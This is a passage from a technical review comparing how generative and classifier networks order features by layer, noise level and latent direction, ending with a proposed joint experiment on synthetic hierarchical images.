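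The generator has 14 layers, two at each resolution. Twenty people chose the layers they thought were best for changing a property, and the last column of the table shows how often they chose the same ones.

| Property | Layers | Resolution in pixels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 4 × 4 | 95% |
| Objects and type of room | 2–5 | 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 | 90% |
| Attributes such as lighting | 6–11 | 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 | 85% |
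| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 256 × 256 | 75% |

The second round of scoring is the main strength of this method, because a direction can separate labelled images without controlling the property in the label. In a model that generated only bedrooms, even the least accurate boundary, for "railroad", separated the images with 72.3% accuracy, although moving a code across it is unlikely to add a railway to a bedroom. The 92% accuracy of the quasi-eigenvectors likewise doesn't show that they control the digit, but the rotations from one digit to the next are evidence that at least some of them do.

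Yang and colleagues also found that the layer could matter more than the direction. Changing the code at the first two layers affected only the layout, even when they used the direction for lighting or colour. In BigGAN, which also receives latent numbers at several layers, the upper six of 12 layers were best for changing attributes.

This order is closer to a hierarchy of parts than anything in the quasi-eigenvector study. To turn a living room into a bedroom, the generator replaced the sofa with a bed and pillows but often kept a lamp in the same place, so the type of room depended largely on which objects it contained. Yang and colleagues did not test whether an object's parts come after the object, though. The order doesn't follow category level, since layout is not a broader category than bedroom, and colour, which can be the coarsest feature of all, comes last.

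The design also explains some of the order, because a separate input at each resolution makes it natural for the 4-by-4 layers to control the layout. Yang and colleagues did not compare the generator with an untrained one. Their scores depended on other classifiers, which they admit were inaccurate for some attributes.

*Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) uses images whose underlying factors were known, so it does not rely on such classifiers. For each of the 16 layers of a StyleGAN, the researchers estimated how much knowing that layer's style code reduces uncertainty about one factor when the others are known. Geometry and illumination were in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, painting style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15.

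In both studies, early layers control shape and late layers control colour, but the results for lighting differ. Yang and colleagues placed indoor lighting in the upper middle layers, whereas the 2026 study placed illumination in the same early layers as geometry. These may be different properties, since switching on a lamp changes the mood of a room, while moving a light source changes the shading across an object. If that explains the difference, a property's layer depends on what the generator has to redraw to change it, and a general label such as "lighting" is not enough to predict the layer.

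## Whether one measurement finds the same order in all three

Yang and colleagues used existing classifiers to decide what each layer of a GAN controls. The ImageNet diffusion experiment relies on a classifier more heavily, because it uses the classifier's layers to define low-level and high-level features. The finding about noise levels is therefore not fully independent of the finding about depth.

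### How the diffusion result depends on a classifier's layers

Sclocchi and colleagues openly assume that the early layers of ConvNeXt hold low-level features. They start from the "empirically known fact" that networks learn more complex features at greater depth, and use ConvNeXt's layers as a "proxy" for the compositional structure of images. Without the assumption about early layers, one cannot conclude from the similarity curves that low-level features outlast the class.

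Part of the result doesn't depend on this assumption. The class transition appears in the classifier's final scores, so it would remain even if the intermediate layers were in no particular order. The pictures of inherited ears and paws don't depend on the layers either. But the crossing of the curves depends entirely on the assumption, and it is the main quantitative evidence that parts of an image persist after its class changes.

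Citing the experiment as further evidence about depth would also be circular. The experiment shows that the order of the layers corresponds to the order of the noise levels, which could happen because both follow compositional level or because both follow spatial scale.

The GAN evidence is less dependent in this way. Wang and Ponce used the first few layers of a trained convolutional network to measure how much an image changes, but comparing pixels gave much the same result. The quasi-eigenvectors depend on a classifier's labels but not its layers.

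The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) partly solves the problem, because the same crossing appears in its exact probabilities, without a classifier. For data of this kind, layers are also a reasonable proxy for levels, since Cagnetta and colleagues used synonym swaps to show that the layers follow the tree.

This doesn't show that ConvNeXt's layers follow the parts of real animals. Sclocchi and colleagues suggest replacing the layers with programs that divide a picture into objects and parts, which would be a more direct test. The artificial experiment also used an ideal denoiser instead of a trained one. Sclocchi and colleagues cite later work showing that U-Nets can approximate belief propagation, but leave open whether trained U-Nets do. Size also rises with level in the RHM, so the repair cannot separate size from level.

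### Reading a diffusion network by layer and by noise level

A diffusion network has layers and also runs at every noise level, so researchers can use the same method to compare layers and to compare noise levels. In *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) used one such method, matching points between photographs. They added noise to two photographs, fed both to a trained U-Net and recorded one layer's activations. For a point in one photograph, such as an animal's eye, they looked for the point in the other with the most similar activations.

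On a test with 12,234 pairs of photographs, features from Stable Diffusion put 52.9% of points close enough to the right place, compared with 38.4% for a version of CLIP trained on largely the same data. Features from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without labels scored 46.3%, compared with 33.9% for DINO, which was also trained on ImageNet without labels.

Tang and colleagues report that more noise and an earlier U-Net layer tend to give more semantic features, while less noise and a later layer give more detail. In classifiers, later layers usually give the more semantic features, probably because a classifier must output a label, while a U-Net must output a value for every pixel.

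The order across noise levels has a simpler explanation, since a network can't represent details that the noise has already hidden. Tang and colleagues also searched for the best layer and noise level for each task, so their scores show that the network represents matching parts but don't measure the order across layers or noise levels.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, studied one layer of the U-Net, the bottleneck in the middle, where the feature maps are smallest. They trained a small network to find a shift in the bottleneck's activations that, for example, made a face smile. The same shift worked on different faces, and doubling it roughly doubled the effect. The shift was also roughly the same at different noise levels.

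This last result suggests that noise levels don't each have their own set of features. The bottleneck direction for a smile stays about the same as the noise falls. But Kwon and colleagues made their edits during the early, noisy part of generation, so this is weaker evidence about low noise. They also lengthened the editing period for attributes that require a larger change, such as turning a face into a Pixar character, so its length reflects how much has to change rather than how abstract the attribute is.

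### Features that change with noise more than with layer

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two axes in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separse sparse autoencoders on three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last steps of generation. They labelled each feature with the objects that usually appeared where it was active, then used the features to predict where the objects in 5,000 prompts would appear in the finished pictures.

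At the first step, when the input is pure noise, the predictions from the middle block scored about 0.26. The score is the area shared by the predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area they cover. Guessing the whole picture would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it, so the result needs to be compared with simple guesses. The predictions improved greatly by the middle step and then levelled off.

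Changing the features gave a clearer order:

| Stage of generation | Moving an object to one corner | Changing the style of the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Early (high noise) | Worked | Changed the layout instead |
| Middle | Failed, with some distortion | Worked |
| Final (low noise) | Failed | Changed only minor textures |

In one picture, trying to move a book during the middle stage turned a teacup into a book instead. The layout was already fixed, but a smaller object could still become a different one.

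Tinaz and colleagues could predict the layout from all three blocks and found no strong specialisation among them. The same method therefore found an order across noise levels but not across layers. However, all three blocks were in or near the bottleneck, and blocks further apart might have differed more.

The order is also hard to describe in terms of abstraction. Tinaz and colleagues call artistic style a more abstract, high-level concept that emerges later, so on their reading features become more abstract as noise falls. But on the usual reading of the class transition, the most abstract feature is determined first. Style also isn't a part of the picture, a broader category than its objects, or something small.

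Their use of separate dictionaries also makes it hard to identify the same feature at different steps. They matched the "cartoon" feature by choosing the one whose object labels had the most similar meaning. If this picked the wrong feature at the first step, the failure to change the style there would be weak evidence of when style emerges. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the problem by learning one code for the whole generation process, so that each feature has its own course over time.

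In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) instead trained one dictionary of 10,240 features on four blocks and all 50 steps of a later model, SDXL. For most concepts, the earliest of the four blocks contributed the most activity throughout, but its share generally fell during generation as the later blocks' shares rose. For concepts such as trains and horses, the leading features in the early block faded as others in a later block became active.

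A concept's place among the layers therefore depends on the noise level, so a statement such as "this block holds objects" is incomplete without the noise level. This finding is more convincing because the blocks differed even though the training method included a penalty that encouraged them to use similar features.

The exact sets of features are less reliable. In the earliest block, the overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the start of generation fell from 0.746 to 0.485. But in a separate test on the top ten features, changing only the random seeds gave an overlap of 0.525. The dictionary also left about 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

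One feature was among the top ten for cats, dogs and horses, and followed the animal's body in all three. This offers a way to test whether broad categories settle at higher noise than narrow ones. If they do, features shared by several species should become active at higher noise than features specific to one species. Lei and Yao traced features for single concepts but did not make this comparison.

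### Leading directions at successive noise levels

Researchers can also compare diffusion models with GANs by finding the directions that have the greatest effect. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, looked for small changes to a noisy image that most affect the U-Net's bottleneck. If J is the matrix that converts a small change v in the noisy image into a change in the bottleneck, the squared size of the effect is

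vᵀJᵀJv.

The leading directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalues. The matrix H that Wang and Ponce used for GANs has the same form, but its J maps changes in the latent vector to changes in features of the finished image. The two methods are therefore nearly the same, but J has different inputs and outputs in each.

As noise fell, the leading directions in diffusion models shifted from low to high spatial frequencies. In examples Park and colleagues interpreted by eye, editing at the highest noise changed a subject's age or species, and editing at 60% of the full process changed nose colour or facial expression. In GANs trained on faces, the leading directions also included age, as well as sex and head direction.

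Variance could explain much of this agreement. An ideal denoiser scales each pattern by the shrinkage factor λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the pattern's variance and σ is the noise level. If a coarse pattern has a variance of 100 and a fine one has a variance of 0.01, the denoiser responds 5,000 times more strongly to the coarse pattern when σ is 10, but only twice as strongly when σ is 0.1. Fine patterns therefore gain influence as the noise falls, even if the data contain no parts.

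Directions applied widely across BigGAN's latent space, while in diffusion models they applied most widely at the start of generation, when noise is highest. In BigGAN, the strengths of directions at one point in the latent space closely matched those at another, with an average correlation of 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. In diffusion models, the leading directions for different images were most alike at the highest noise and then diverged. A direction found for one face worked on others at the highest noise, but much less well at 60%.

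How much the leading directions changed between noise levels also depended on the training data. They stayed fairly similar in a model trained on aligned photographs of faces but changed much more in one trained on ImageNet. If noise levels followed a fixed scale of abstraction, one would expect the dataset to matter less.

### A proof that GANs can learn by resolution

In *Forward Super-Resolution*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2021) prove that a GAN can learn a certain kind of hierarchical data efficiently. They assume that an unknown network generates the images, and that each of its hidden layers produces the image at one resolution. If S_ℓ is layer ℓ's activations for the whole image, then

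S_ℓ = ReLU(V_ℓ S_(ℓ−1) − b_ℓ) and X_ℓ = W_ℓ S_ℓ,

where X_ℓ is the image at resolution ℓ and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Their theorem says that a generator with the same structure can come within a small error ε of the unknown network. The training time and number of examples grow only as a power of d/ε, where d is the size of an image patch.

The proof needs several further assumptions. The number of layers is fixed, only a few features are active in any patch, and features in the same patch rarely occur together. The learner receives every training image at every resolution, and the output layers start from an estimate based on the covariance of image patches. Different parts of the generator also train against different discriminators, and Allen-Zhu and Li describe the use of a single discriminator for the whole generator as an open problem.

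They support some of these assumptions with a small GAN trained on photographs of churches. Its activations became sparse without a sparsity penalty, and its hidden layers could produce images of churches at increasing resolutions. But they also supplied low-resolution copies of the photographs during that training.

The theorem is therefore about spatial scale, and its assumptions already assign one scale to each layer. It shows that a GAN can learn such a hierarchy, but it doesn't show that an ordinary GAN would find one in full-size images. It also doesn't order the latent directions. The learned generator matches the unknown one only after a linear change to its input, such as a rotation, so the layers could be in the right order even if the individual latent numbers had no meaning.

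### One latent space or many

A GAN's latent vector determines the whole image, but a diffusion model has no single equivalent. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) argues that diffusion models spread this control across many layers. The evidence comes from generating two images side by side and, at every step, replacing one layer's activations in the first with those from the second.

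In almost all the models, some layers mainly controlled structure, others content, and others colour and surface detail, but the positions of these layers varied. The content layers came before the surface layers in most models but after them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In SDXL the most important layers were in the bottleneck and just after it, while in Kandinsky they were all in the second half of the network. This is strong evidence against a universal order across the layers of diffusion models.

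It also seems to conflict with the lack of specialisation that Tinaz and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the two tests measure different things, and every block may contain information about the layout even if the layout changes only when certain blocks are replaced.

The size of the bottleneck supports Schaerf's contrast. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) treats the bottleneck's activations at all steps as one latent space. For a model of faces 256 pixels wide, each step has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 activations, so 50 steps have about 1.6 million, compared with 196,608 numbers in the image. Unlike a GAN's latent vector of 100 or 512 numbers, this space is not a compressed summary of the image.

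The latent spaces of GANs and diffusion models also seem to be organised differently. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) describes a study of how both kinds of model represent colours. In StyleGAN, colours that people see as similar had similar representations, but in diffusion models they did not.

GANs and diffusion models are more alike than they first appear. StyleGAN has one latent space, but its layers also divide up layout, objects and colour. If a diffusion model adds no random noise during generation, its starting noise and prompt together determine the whole picture. However, the starting noise has no useful arrangement, since small changes to it can produce an entirely different image.

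### The five orders side by side

The table also includes the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM).

| Axis | What is in order | Meaning of abstraction | Direction of the order | Role of labels and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier depth | Features that a probe or a person can identify | Mostly compositional level, mixed with spatial scale | Colours and lines first, structured parts and objects later | Labels usually guide training; filter sizes limit early features |
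| Noise level | Features that become fixed during generation | Spatial scale and variance, possibly compositional level | Layout and class first, fine detail last | White noise produces much of the order; a classifier's layers defined feature level on ImageNet |
| GAN directions | Directions with large or small effects on the image | Variance rank | Pose and size first, background and shading later | Quasi-eigenvectors need labels and have no order; metric-based directions need no labels |
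| GAN layers | Properties that each layer's input controls | Mostly spatial scale | Layout, objects, lighting, then colour | Each layer has its own input and resolution; classifiers scored the results |
| RBM modes | Singular directions of the weight matrix | Variance rank | Highest variance first | No labels; the chosen unit variances decide which modes the RBM leaves out |

Spatial scale or variance could explain most of the order in every row except the first. They fit the order by classifier depth less well, because sky can be read from early layers and whiskers from late ones. "First" also means closest to the input in a classifier, but earliest in generation in the noise row.

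### A joint experiment on data with known levels

To test whether these are the same order, researchers could train a classifier, a diffusion model and a GAN on the same artificial images. Rules like those of the RHM would generate each image by dividing a class into parts, and those into smaller parts, over several levels down to small marks. A program given the rules could then identify the parts in any new image and their levels, without the need for another network.

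The researchers would need two sets of images that follow the same rules but are drawn differently. In the first set, changing a high-level part would alter large, bright areas, while swapping synonyms at the bottom level would make little visible difference. In the second, swapping synonyms would alter large, bright areas, while changing a high-level part would alter only small, faint marks. The order by compositional level would then match the order by size and variance in the first set and reverse it in the second.

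They could then measure all three models by level:

1. In the classifier, replace one part in the input, keeping the change in pixels equal for every level, and record how much each layer's activations change.
2. In the diffusion model, run forward-backward experiments at each noise level and record which parts come back different.
3. In the GAN, move along each latent direction, or change the input to one layer, and record which parts of the image change.

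Changes at different levels are easy to confuse. If a class has two large parts, each with two smaller parts, each with two marks, a single change to a large part may also change its two smaller parts and their four marks. The program should therefore count a change only at the highest level where it occurs. In the GAN, the researchers should also adjust the step sizes so that every direction changes the pixels by the same amount. Otherwise, directions with large effects would seem to control high-level parts simply because they change the image more.

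If all three models order features by compositional level, the order should be the same in both sets. Deeper classifier layers should respond more selectively to higher-level parts, the class should settle before the marks as the diffusion model removes noise, and the leading GAN directions should control high-level parts. If the diffusion model's noise levels and the GAN's directions instead follow variance, their orders should reverse in the second set. The classifier might keep the same order because it still has to combine marks into parts to recognise the class.

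Several controls would show how much the design contributes to the order. Untrained copies of the networks should have no order by level. Using noise that matches the images' spectrum would test whether white noise produces the order in the diffusion model, and giving the GAN a single input would test the effect of a separate input for each layer. A third set of images could keep the marks but combine them at random. Any order that remained could not come from the rules.

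The comparison would be fair only if every model had learned the rules at all levels. If a GAN drew correct small parts but combined them into impossible animals, its lack of high-level directions would show only that it had not learned the high-level rules.
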